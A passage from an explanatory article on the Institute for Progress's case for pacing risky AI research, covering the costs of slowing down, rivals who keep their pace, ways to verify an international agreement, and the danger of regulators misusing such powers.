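Slower progress would delay the benefits of AI, which could include new medicines and faster economic growth. A delayed cure would come too late for some patients. IFP replies that a limit on the riskiest research needn't slow innovation as a whole, because the same people and chips could go to medical tools or spreading the use of existing models. Progress under such a limit could still be much faster than it is today. This is plausible if the limit is narrow, but regulators may find it hard to separate risky research from the rest when the same methods improve both.

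Rivals may also refuse to slow down. Suppose in the hypothetical case the leading companies halve their pace at the first sign, while developers four to seven months behind keep theirs. The leaders would reach the dangerous level after about 28 months instead of 14. But their rivals would get there after 18 to 21 months, so governments would gain only four to seven months. They could gain somewhat more if the rivals depend on copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' answers.

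To get the full 14 months, governments would need an agreement they could check. IFP describes several ways to check compliance. Devices in a data centre could measure its power use to infer what kind of work it was doing. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of its calculations. A trusted AI system could examine secret records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. None of these methods is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP warns that without them, "pacing" could come to mean a complete halt, because a halt is easier to check.

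Limits on AI development would also give the state considerable power over a valuable industry. Officials could use that power to play favourites, as they could with emergency powers, but a limit on progress might last for years. IFP therefore opposes creating any regulator that officials could easily misuse, or rules that put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. But refusing to prepare could lead to worse laws. If a serious incident frightened the public, politicians might turn to crude measures such as a ban on data centres, which would also block the use of AI for defence.

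Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI. A mandatory American slowdown is therefore unlikely while he is president, and China has little reason to accept limits that American companies don't face. But a government can fund the research that would make an agreement possible without favouring a slowdown. If it delays that research until it wants an agreement, it may have to accept either a promise it can't check or no limit.
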